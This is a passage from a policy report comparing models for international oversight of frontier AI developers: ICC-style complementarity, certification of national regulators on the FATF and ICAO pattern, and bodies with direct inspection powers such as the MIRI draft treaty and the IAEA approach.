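The closest alternative would need no new institution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that people challenge a state's failure to regulate AI before existing human rights tribunals, as climate campaigners have done. One such climate challenge succeeded in April 2024, when the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. As under complementarity, national courts come first, because applicants must normally try them before going to an international tribunal.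 But these tribunals rule against states and cannot order a company to do anything. The United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and China belongs to no regional human rights court.

### Why leave the work to states

The usual argument for review on failure is that states give up less sovereignty. Any agreement on advanced AI would have to win over governments that dislike being monitored, and *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists intrusive monitoring of states' own AI agents among the hurdles. In 2025 *Silicon Sovereigns* saw no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. National leaders called for an international institution in September 2026, which suggests that the appetite has grown, but the United States and China did not sign the call. Under complementarity, they would lose control only over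 the cases they had neglected.

At a *Public hearing of the Office of the Prosecutor* (2003), Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a British lawyer who had helped negotiate the Rome Statute, called sovereignty "really an irrelevance". In her account, national courts came first because they are the best place to deal with these crimes when they are genuinely available. If she was right, the case for giving an AI body the same rule depends on whether national regulators would do the job better than an international body. It is fair to assume that national courts are better placed to handle war crimes, but it is much less obvious that national regulators are better placed to test frontier models, because most countries have never done it.

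Sovereignty also counts for less when one country's choices endanger others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accepts that parts of AI policy touch national security, but gives more weight to the effects of domestic policies on other countries and favours an international regulator with binding enforcement powers. Liss (2025), in *Complementarity and the Normative Structure of International Criminal Law*, thinks that scholars have never properly justified deference to states, and argues that sovereignty deserves respect only insofar as it secures people's equal dignity under the rule of law. Liss is writing about crimes, but if the same argument applied to AI, a home state that let its companies put foreigners at risk would have little claim to deference.

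One survey experiment found mixed evidence that deference reassures the public. Zvobgo and Chaudoin (2022), in *Complementarity and Public Views on Overlapping Domestic and International Courts*, surveyed 10,402 people in Georgia, Israel, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. A randomly chosen group read that the ICC acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to investigate, and everyone then said whether they supported an ICC investigation involving their country. According to the researchers' later summary, *Can the International Criminal Court restore its image?*, the information raised support in Israel from 25% to 32%. It lowered support in the United States from 73% to 69% and in South Africa by two points, and made almost no difference in Georgia and the Philippines. They suggest that many people see the rule as a superficial check, because the Court itself decides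 whether national efforts are good enough and has to criticise the country before it can act. Presenting an AI body as a last resort may therefore not win over voters. The survey is weaker evidence about governments, which negotiate treaties and care about the legal details.

The practical argument for relying on states is that they generally have the best access to evidence and witnesses, and the resources to hold trials, as experts pointed out in a 2003 paper for the ICC. A national AI regulator has the same advantages if it can send inspectors into data centres, question engineers and protect whistleblowers under its own law. But an international body would step in only where the regulator was not doing this, so it would have to work without the regulator's help.

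The paper also noted that one court can handle only so many prosecutions. Luis Moreno Ocampo went further when he became the Court's first Prosecutor. He said that an absence of trials in The Hague would be a major success if it meant that national courts were working. I think this argument is weaker for AI.

Few companies train frontier models, so an international body could in principle examine every one of those companies. A body that waited for national enforcement to fail would also need people who could test a model at short notice, and such people are scarce and expensive to keep on standby.

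Complementarity also gives states a reason to act. According to the International Center for Transitional Justice, it places the onus on them to investigate and prosecute. A government may also do the work itself to avoid having outsiders do it, though how often this happens is disputed. Anne-Marie Slaughter and William Burke-White generalized the idea in *The Future of International Law Is Domestic* (2006), arguing that international law should strengthen national institutions, back them up and compel them to act, as EU law does with its members. They also warned that politicians can use an international mandate for their own purposes, such as jailing dissidents in the name of counterterrorism. A government might likewise cite its duties to an AI body when punishing a developer it disliked for other reasons. The ICC's test would not catch this, because it is designed mainly to detect leniency.

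### The ICC's test in AI terms

The table shows what each part of the ICC's test would mean for an AI regulator. Neither Pearce nor Bajgar and Horenovsky do this analysis, and the table is original to this report.

| At the ICC | For an AI body | Where the analogy holds | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case is a person and their conduct | One developer's handling of one danger in one model, such as its tests for help with biological weapons | It names a responsible party and a specific duty, so a fine over privacy would not count | Companies update models constantly, and other companies build on them |
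| Inaction | No authority can show test results, demands for documents or interviews about that model | The body need not prove why nothing happened | A state with no safety law is inactive on every model |
| Shielding | A regulator clears a model on tests it knows to be inadequate, or imposes a token fine to keep the body out | The motive is the same, to protect someone the government values | Leniency may be an open and sincere policy |
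| Unjustified delay | A review drags on while the model stays on sale | Dates and files can prove it | Weeks may matter, not years, and a delay before release protects the public |
| Lack of independence | Ministers overrule the testers, or the company picks and pays them | Staff and payment records can prove it | Almost every home state wants its developers to succeed, and may be their customer |
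| Inability | The authority cannot run an agreed set of tests or get access to the model | A state can hand the case over voluntarily, as Congo did with Katanga | The courts and police work normally, and no one's tests are fully reliable |
| The Court tries the suspect | The body tests the model, publishes the result and tells the company to pause or withdraw it | It deals with the company directly | It needs access that the company may refuse, and released weights cannot be recalled |

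What counts as a case could differ from rule to rule. For limits on training, the natural unit is a training run or the data centre where it takes place. For incident reporting it is the incident, which is the closest thing to a crime because something has already happened. Most treaty proposals start from training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and finds that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The thresholds it lists range from 10^21 operations to 10^25, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure and the chips come from few suppliers, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount a given model needs, so the thresholds would need regular revision. A threshold like this is a good way to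 decide which models a state must deal with, but a poor way to decide whether the state has dealt with them, because that depends on which dangers it looked for.

The biggest difference is in the row on inaction. Murder is a crime everywhere, so every state has a law it could use against a war criminal, and ICC cases arise when the state does not use it. Many states have no binding safety rules for frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that eleven of the twenty have provisions in all four areas of governance it examines, but that these rarely amount to binding duties on the companies that build the models. The bodies with enforcement powers are generally not the ones responsible for AI. In such a country, the AI institute could say that it has no powers, and the regulator with powers could say that AI is not its job.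 Under the ICC's approach, neither excuse would keep the AI body out, because the only question would be whether anyone was dealing with the case. That is a strength of the rule, but it also means that the AI body could take up nearly every case in those countries from its first day. Intervention would then be routine until they passed their own laws, even though states accept the rule because they expect intervention to be rare.

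The ICC's test of inability is harder to apply to AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If ability required a perfect test, every authority would be unable, including the international body. A state's ability would have to be judged against a list of tests that the members had agreed on, which the body would update as methods improved. A state that could not run those tests might need only visiting experts or a loan of equipment, so taking the case away from it would often be the wrong response. Positive complementarity, in which the international body helps states act themselves, would therefore matter more than it does at the ICC.

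A company could also release its model while a state's challenge was still pending. Llerena proposes a solution modelled on drug control. Under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, an international commission may provisionally put a substance under the strictest controls before making a final decision, and member states must apply them. Llerena would give an AI commission the same power over models, with a right of appeal for states afterwards. This would solve the timing problem, but it would let the commission act before anyone had shown that the home state had failed.

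### Prosecution and prevention

The ICC's rule determines which of two authorities may try a person. Only one should, because trying someone twice for the same act is unfair. That objection does not apply to two regulators testing the same model. The company would complain about the expense and about more people having access to its secrets, but the second test might catch what the first missed. An AI body therefore does not need a rule for choosing between authorities in the way that a criminal court does. Governments may still want one to protect their sovereignty and their secrets, but it would mean fewer tests.

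Prosecution also concerns a past act and ends with a verdict. A regulator oversees the same company month after month, and may handle one year's model well but neglect the next year's. The body would therefore have to keep reassessing whether a state is willing to enforce the rules.

The rule should transfer best to enforcement after something has gone wrong, such as investigating an incident, fining a company or withdrawing a model. In these cases there is an event, and the body can compare the state's response with it. Before a release there is usually no such event. One remedy would be to require the home state to notify the body of each frontier model before release and list the tests the state had run, with silence counting as inaction. The body could then find a failure in time to act on it. But it would also be checking every frontier model and every authority responsible for one,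 instead of reviewing a state's work only after a failure.

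## The case for reviewing national regulators continuously

An international body can leave enforcement to states and still check their work regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under such continuous review, each national AI authority would periodically have to show that its rules meet a common standard and that it enforces them. Governments already accept such checks on their aviation regulators and their controls against money laundering, and the most detailed proposal for AI borrows from both.

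### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others at universities and research institutes. They leave out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to take much longer. Their main worry is competition between countries. A country can hold all its developers to the same minimum standard, but it may keep that standard low if other countries do.

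The plan assumes that the leading AI countries will regulate their own developers, probably through licences and legal liability. Their regulators would share what they learned, exchange experts and help other countries set up similar agencies. Once enough governments agreed on minimum standards, a group of like-minded states could found the IAIO to maintain them.

The standards would describe what a national system must contain. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a country issues three kinds of licence. The first is for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Before training starts, the developer tells the regulator what data and hardware it will use, and either the developer or a third party evaluates the risks. The second licence is for the developer itself and depends on its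 security and past compliance. The third is for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators may not sell computing power to unlicensed developers and must report customers who train frontier models.

The IAIO would then assess whether a country has put these standards into law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. It would not normally deal with the companies directly. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to examine its developers, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

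A certificate matters because the other members would refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. Each member would do this under its own law, so the IAIO would need no power to punish anyone, and the arrangement might not even need a treaty. Trager and colleagues think world trade rules, which make exceptions for safety and national security, would allow the bans as long as they are not a disguised way of protecting domestic industry.

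In a stronger version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate. When a government breaks an international agreement, others normally have to find the political will to punish it, and each would prefer to leave that to someone else. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and governments that wanted to spare an offender would have to organise a change in the rules. But this version would be harder to launch. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow until the restrictions became optional again, or the whole agreement might collapse.

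Trager and colleagues do not settle who should run the IAIO. They note that the five permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge more. Some might also use the reviews to learn about their rivals' companies. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. The IAIO could be a UN agency, a private non-profit or a partnership between governments and others, and it could start with a few countries and grow.

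### What came of the proposal

Trager and colleagues proposed that a global summit start the process and that governments agree on the structure within six months. They noted that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty for civil aviation in about a month in 1944. More than three years after the proposal, no government has set up an IAIO, and researchers have mostly developed parts of the idea.

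One of these parts is how a national regulator would find out what developers are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which Trager co-wrote, proposes enlisting the companies that rent out computing power. These companies already hold billing records and basic technical data, which are probably enough to show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computation it has used. They could keep these records for regulators, verify customers' identities and cut off developers without a licence. They cannot currently tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test without access to its code and data. An IAIO reviewer could therefore compare a regulator's list of licensed training runs with the cloud companies' records, but would learn little from them about the quality of the testing. Heim and colleagues also think their scheme needs many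 countries to take part, or AI work will move to places with less oversight.

Other work has moved away from certifying states. Scholefield and colleagues, who cite the 2023 plan, propose that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of developers, with authority to pause development. Trager co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns independent audits of the leading companies. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a regime to stop the spread of dangerous AI, a regime based on verification and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

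*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies. It warns that governments have recently tended to extend existing rules and organisations instead of founding new ones, and that the United States has been moving from treaties to nonbinding agreements. Certification fits these trends better than a body modelled on the ICC, which would need a treaty to have any power over companies.

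In the autumn of 2026, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argued that technology executives' warnings about AI's dangers make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that the development and release of frontier models can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Continuous review of national regulators depends on Martin and Kelly being right about auditing, because a reviewer cannot tell whether a regulator is doing its job if the regulator cannot check the companies.

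The plan's assumption about national regulation has not held up well in the United States, which matters most because it is home to most leading developers. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) reported in August that US vetting of frontier models was still voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. Under the 2023 standards, the United States would not qualify for a certificate. The IAIO would have to open without the United States or lower its standards to admit it.

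### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the closest working example of a body that grades governments on how well they police private companies. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later began to target terrorist financing too. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as how banks identify their customers and how the police trace criminal money. The FATF and its nine regional partner bodies apply them to more than 200 countries and territories. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that many states adopt the standards without being full members, because they consider it in their own interest.

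The FATF calls these reviews mutual evaluations because officials from other governments conduct them. The reviewers read the country's laws and spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks. They then grade its laws against each recommendation and its results on eleven outcomes, such as whether it prosecutes money launderers and confiscates their money. The full membership discusses the report and adopts it. The last round took about ten years, and the FATF has cut the cycle to six years for the round that began in 2024.

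A country with bad enough grades usually gets a year to improve before the FATF considers putting it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Countries on that list must carry out an agreed plan of reforms. The "black list" is for the worst cases. In October 2022 the FATF added Myanmar to the black list, which already included Iran and North Korea.

The FATF has no penalties of its own. It calls on governments to make their banks take extra care with customers from blacklisted countries and, in the most serious cases, to restrict business with them. It does not ask for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, but many banks make them anyway. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Even a government that wants to get off the grey list may need more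 than two years to do so. South Africa was on it from February 2023 to October 2025.

Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But the FATF's own assessment that year showed that the new laws could have little effect in practice. About half of the countries had the rules they needed to find out who really owns a company, and fewer than one in ten were doing so effectively. Trager and colleagues concede that nobody can measure money laundering well enough to say how much the system has reduced it.

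### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for flying and has audited national regulators since 1999. Its auditors look at how a state makes its aviation laws, licenses pilots, approves aircraft, investigates accidents and oversees its airports and airlines, but they do not certify airlines.

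Between 2005 and 2010 ICAO audited almost all its members in turn. It has since replaced this cycle with continuous monitoring, in which it collects information from states, can require a government to answer questions about a specific weakness, and sends auditors where the risks seem greatest. It publishes each state's level of compliance, which averaged a little under 70% worldwide in the early 2020s.

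ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", meaning that a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. ICAO cannot ground airlines, so other governments impose the consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its regulator fails. The EU and China have related policies.

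After a 2015 audit, ICAO raised a significant safety concern about how Thailand's regulator approved airlines. Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and in December the FAA stopped them from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand reorganised its regulator, and ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017. The FAA kept its restriction until April 2025, so the two assessors disagreed for more than seven years about whether the regulator was good enough.

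Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence for audits, because they began only in 1999 and because aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved greatly over the period. The treaties that required common standards probably helped, but we cannot separate their effect from that of these other improvements using accident totals alone.

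The Boeing 737 MAX is a more useful case for AI. The FAA approved the aircraft, and crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The United States had scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits, and the FAA was perhaps the most respected aviation regulator in the world. But it had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing was an industrial champion competing with a foreign rival. ICAO's good marks for the American system may still have been right, because a sound system can fail on one product, perhaps most likely when a powerful national company is involved.

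### How this differs from complementarity

Complementarity and continuous review both leave the daily work to national authorities but place different requirements on them. The ICC column below is based on Articles 13 to 19 of the Rome Statute.

| | ICC | FATF | ICAO | IAIO, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a review | The Prosecutor, a state party or the Security Council | The FATF, on a timetable | ICAO, according to risk | The IAIO, for each country that wants a certificate |
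| What it covers | One person and their conduct | A country's laws against money laundering and how they work | A country's whole system of aviation oversight | A country's whole system of AI oversight |
| What the state has to show | That it is genuinely dealing with the same case | That its laws meet the standards and produce results | That it can oversee its own industry | That it has adopted the standards and can enforce them |
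| What follows a failure | The Court may try the suspect | A place on the grey or black list | A published safety concern | No certificate |
| Who applies the penalty | The Court, if a state arrests the suspect | Governments and banks | Other countries' regulators | Other members, through their trade laws |

An AI body working like the ICC could not act on skipped safety tests until it heard about them. Continuous review does not depend on suspicion, so a regulator with three employees and no access to models would have to reveal this at its next review, perhaps before any company had released anything dangerous. Continuous review is also less insulting, because every country goes through the same process, whereas an international court has to accuse a particular government of protecting a particular suspect.

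Continuous review also applies a different standard from the ICC's. It openly grades regulators on competence, which the negotiators of the Rome Statute did not want judges to do to national prosecutors. A rich country with an incompetent AI institute would not count as "unable" under the ICC's test, but it should fail an IAIO review.

Under continuous review, reviewers judge a national system as a whole, as Newton wanted the ICC to do. They do not presume good faith, however, because the country has to produce the evidence. If reviewers also graded results, laws and a record of fines alone would not satisfy them.

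The greatest weakness of continuous review is that it does not single out the company at fault. When a country loses its certificate, the penalty falls on all its AI companies, including the careful ones, and nobody examines the model that caused the problem. Under complementarity, an international body could take up that one model and leave the others alone. If a company skips its tests, continuous review might improve its regulator by next year, but it offers no immediate remedy.

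### Objections

The scheme could cost a great deal. The FATF needs a team of experts, a visit and a long report for every country it evaluates, and ICAO has a permanent audit staff. An AI body would have fewer countries to study closely, because few have frontier developers, although licences for large data centres would add more countries. The harder problem is finding reviewers, because few people can judge safety tests. Trager and colleagues argue that pooling would save money, since an IAIO could monitor companies for several small countries. That seems right for small countries, but pooling would not increase the number of experts.

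Governments will also worry about secrets. States with less advanced industries may want to use the organisation to find out how the leaders build their models, and Trager and colleagues note that states are thought to have used the IAEA in this way for nuclear technology. They propose keeping international staff out of the companies, so that the domestic regulator acts as a "firewall". But a reviewer who never sees test results can hardly judge the tests, and even setting a standard may require secret knowledge. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold ought to fall, but explaining why would reveal to rivals that such a method existed.

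The IAEA faced a similar difficulty when governments began giving it intelligence about hidden nuclear sites. It let only a few employees see the intelligence, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. An AI body could do the same, or it could accept a threshold that a government recommended without explaining its reasons. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to reduce the problem but not remove it. Among the options that Ho and colleagues describe, reviewing national regulators is more intrusive than letting states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, and less intrusive than sending inspectors into their data centres. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it.

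The most convincing objection is that countries will learn to pass reviews without regulating well. The FATF figures show that governments adopt laws much faster than they learn to apply them. The FATF can count convictions and confiscated money, but it is hard to know what an AI reviewer would count. A country without serious incidents may have an excellent regulator, or it may have been lucky or have no AI developers. Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO assess outcomes, as the FATF does, but they do not say which outcomes.

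An IAIO could give every national authority the same model, with a dangerous ability hidden in it, and see which authorities found it. Medical laboratories already take part in similar schemes, where an organiser sends all of them the same sample and compares their answers. Such a test would measure an authority's skill much better than reading statutes would. It would not reveal whether the authority used that skill on its country's most valuable company, and the failure to do so is what went wrong with the 737 MAX.

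Trade penalties are the other weak point. Thailand's airlines needed to land in Tokyo and Seoul more than Japan and South Korea needed them. American AI companies want foreign customers too, but many of those customers would find it painful to give up American models, and their governments know it. The ban that Trager and colleagues propose is also very broad. It would cover goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country. According to Ho and colleagues, billions of people already used AI every day in 2023, so the ban could apply to almost any product whose designers had used a chatbot. It would also be harder to enforce than a ban on flights, because customs officers cannot see which model wrote the software in a car. Once a company has published a model's weights, there may be no import to stop. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical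 goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

Defenders of trade penalties cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much likelier to achieve their intended effects. Advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so refusing to export them may work better than refusing imports. Members could also start with a narrower penalty than a ban on everything a country sells. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and most other countries followed within two, before the FAA did. They did so without an ICAO finding that the American system was deficient, and they kept buying other American aircraft. Members of an AI agreement could likewise refuse a single untested model, and revoke a regulator's certificate only if it repeatedly let such models through.

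## The cases for a body with direct powers and for national enforcement alone

Under both complementarity and certification, national authorities police the companies and the international body deals mainly with governments. Some researchers think this leaves the body too far from the companies to prevent a disaster. They would give it direct powers to inspect developers or order them to stop without waiting for a national authority. The US government, by contrast, wants no international regulator.

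### When one failure is too many

A body that acts only after a state has failed can do a lot of good if people can recover from the failure, but otherwise it comes too late. Even a small yearly risk adds up quickly. As an invented example, suppose five states host companies that could build a catastrophically dangerous model, and each national regulator has a 2% chance per year of letting one through. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one failure within ten years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An international body could then find the regulator unwilling or unable to act, but the catastrophe would already have happened.

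Inspectors with direct access to the companies might catch half of what the regulators missed. On the same assumptions, that would cut the probability to about 40%, which is still far too high. So the people who worry most about irreversible failure tend to want a ban on dangerous training as well as better inspection.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and their text is closely related to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could well cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping. People usually count the Nuclear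 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success, although it did not keep India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that even one such exception would be too many for superintelligence.

They also argue that regulators could not make development safe by holding companies to a standard, because no one, including regulators and any international standards body, yet knows how to make such a system safe.

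### What the MIRI draft would ban, and who would check

The draft sets limits on the computation that anyone may use to train a model.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
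| More than 10^23 for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not train better ones by using more computation.

They might still do it with better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into much more efficient training and better AI chips. This ban is probably the hardest part of their proposal to enforce, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could do some of the work in secret.

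To enforce the limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Working at half speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could reach the lower limit easily but would struggle to reach the upper one.

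The United States and China would run the scheme as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, maintain the list of permitted methods and order a pause if a training run showed worrying signs. In an urgent case, its director could change the computation limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If engineers managed to build the necessary hardware, the council might be able to switch off chips remotely.

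States would still do most of the work that requires police and courts. Each would find and register the chips on its territory, outlaw the banned training and research, and punish violations. Governments would also supply most of the intelligence about secret projects and give whistleblowers asylum. So even under one of the most far-reaching proposals, national authorities would enforce the law against companies and researchers. Unlike under complementarity, foreign inspectors would be in the data centres from the start, and a company would need their permission before beginning a large training run.

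The draft is weakest against cheating by a great power. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the Executive Council agreed, so the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, by military force if necessary. That is a frightening remedy to rely on when both countries have nuclear weapons.

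They admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under it. They also warn that monitoring would get harder once existing models could do much of the research towards better ones, because inspectors would then have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. The companies' models already do part of that research, so the draft may need stricter checks than it contains.

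### A treaty that would pause development conditionally

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder arrangement, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would let companies train large models as long as a network of national AI safety institutes was satisfied with the results. The institutes would set a computation threshold and test every model above it at intervals during training, with access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it could work only if the United States and China joined.

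Development of a model should stop unless an institute is convinced that the risk is acceptable, so the institute would not have to show that the model was dangerous. This would solve the ICC's timing problem, because the tests would take place before any national authority had failed.

Scholefield and colleagues describe the network as having authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions give it less. The institutes would judge the risk, and the states parties would then have to make the company stop. States would "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. The provisions include no remedy if a home state ignored the institutes' judgment, so a government that wanted its company to continue could probably let it.

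The home state might also control the verdict. The most sensitive tests need security clearances and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other institutes would then have to recognise its results. For the riskiest models, the treaty could end up working much like national enforcement, except that foreign experts would read the reports.

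### How nuclear inspectors share the work with states

Both proposals draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors have shared their work with national authorities since the early 1970s. Governments had to decide how to check that countries without nuclear weapons were not secretly building them. According to the IAEA, the basic idea was for a national organisation in each state to "lay the foundations for international safeguards" as far as possible.

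The model agreement that the IAEA uses with these countries sets out the division. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, with separate books for each of many small areas. For each area and period, it calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The inspectors then check the figures with their own measurements, and use devices such as cameras and seals to see whether anyone has moved anything. They must make full use of the state's system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily, but they may not rely on it alone. For each area, they conclude how much material is missing, with a margin of error. The amount is rarely exactly zero, because nobody can measure every gram.

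The IAEA inspects without waiting for a national authority to fail, so its system is closer to continuous review than to complementarity. It goes further than certification because its inspectors enter the plants. But once it finds a problem, the IAEA has less power than the ICC, which can try the suspect. The IAEA cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its board can call on the state to act without delay, and can report the state to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no material has gone missing.

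IAEA safeguards give useful but limited results. In 2024 the agency applied them in 190 states, 137 of which had both a full agreement and a protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of these. In another 61, it could vouch only for the material that governments had declared. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with undeclared data centres.

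*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happens when a state breaks the rules. Iran began a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century. After the IAEA reported it, Security Council sanctions helped bring about a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States pulled out two years later. The body that polices the ban on chemical weapons works similarly. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council. Wasil concludes that such bodies are good at establishing facts but depend on the great powers for any response to a violation.

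International inspectors sometimes cannot establish the facts either. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb within a month. In July 2025, it told Iran that a check of Iran's stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). Iran had shut inspectors out of the sites that the United States and Israel bombed that June. It had not let them back in by 19 November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

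A one-month goal would also be far too slow for AI. At the speed per chip used in the earlier example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors would need to be on site continuously, as Scher and colleagues propose, or the chips would need built-in monitoring that an owner could not tamper with. In 2025 they thought a good version of such hardware was two to five years away.

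Two further differences make the nuclear model hard to copy. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count chips, but no comparable measurement shows that a model is safe. An AI inspectorate could therefore use the IAEA's methods much more easily to enforce limits on training than to judge safety tests. The nuclear agreements also put the heaviest duties on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers chose which of their own plants to open to inspection. In AI, the countries with the most advanced technology most need inspecting.

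### Why the United States wants no international regulator

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said he preferred cooperation among independent nations to management by a bureaucracy. He rejected global governance of AI again at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

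Vice President JD Vance had given the economic reasons at the Paris summit a year earlier. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from new competitors. He also warned foreign governments against putting more pressure on American technology companies. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025, also criticises the international bodies themselves, saying that they have favoured burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to influence their standards on surveillance.

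The fear of Chinese influence is a serious objection to direct powers. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector from China could refuse an American company permission to train a model, and officials would see the company's code and data. The objection is weaker against complementarity, because the United States could keep an international body out by properly enforcing the rules on its own companies.

The argument about innovation counts against strict rules, whoever enforces them. An international minimum might even reduce the economic cost of regulation for the United States, since its companies would no longer face rivals with laxer rules. But this would work only if those rivals obeyed the minimum, and American officials have little confidence that China would.

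President Trump is open to some international checks on dangerous technology. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty against biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. The United States seems more willing to accept international verification of other countries' work in biology than of its own companies' work in AI.

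People can favour national enforcement without sharing these views. Governments already have courts, police and legal power over the companies on their territory. An international body would take years to set up, and governments might put off their own laws while they waited. A weak body could also do harm by approving poor regulators, because other countries might then stop checking for themselves.

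### Enforcing rules through market access

A government can also police foreign companies that want to sell in its country. The best-known example is what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company must follow EU rules to sell in Europe, and if making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate one for Europe, it will follow those rules everywhere.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based, evaluate the models itself and order a company to withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Unlike a body modelled on the ICC, the Commission does not have to show that the developer's home state is unwilling or unable to act, but it can use these powers only to protect the EU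 market.

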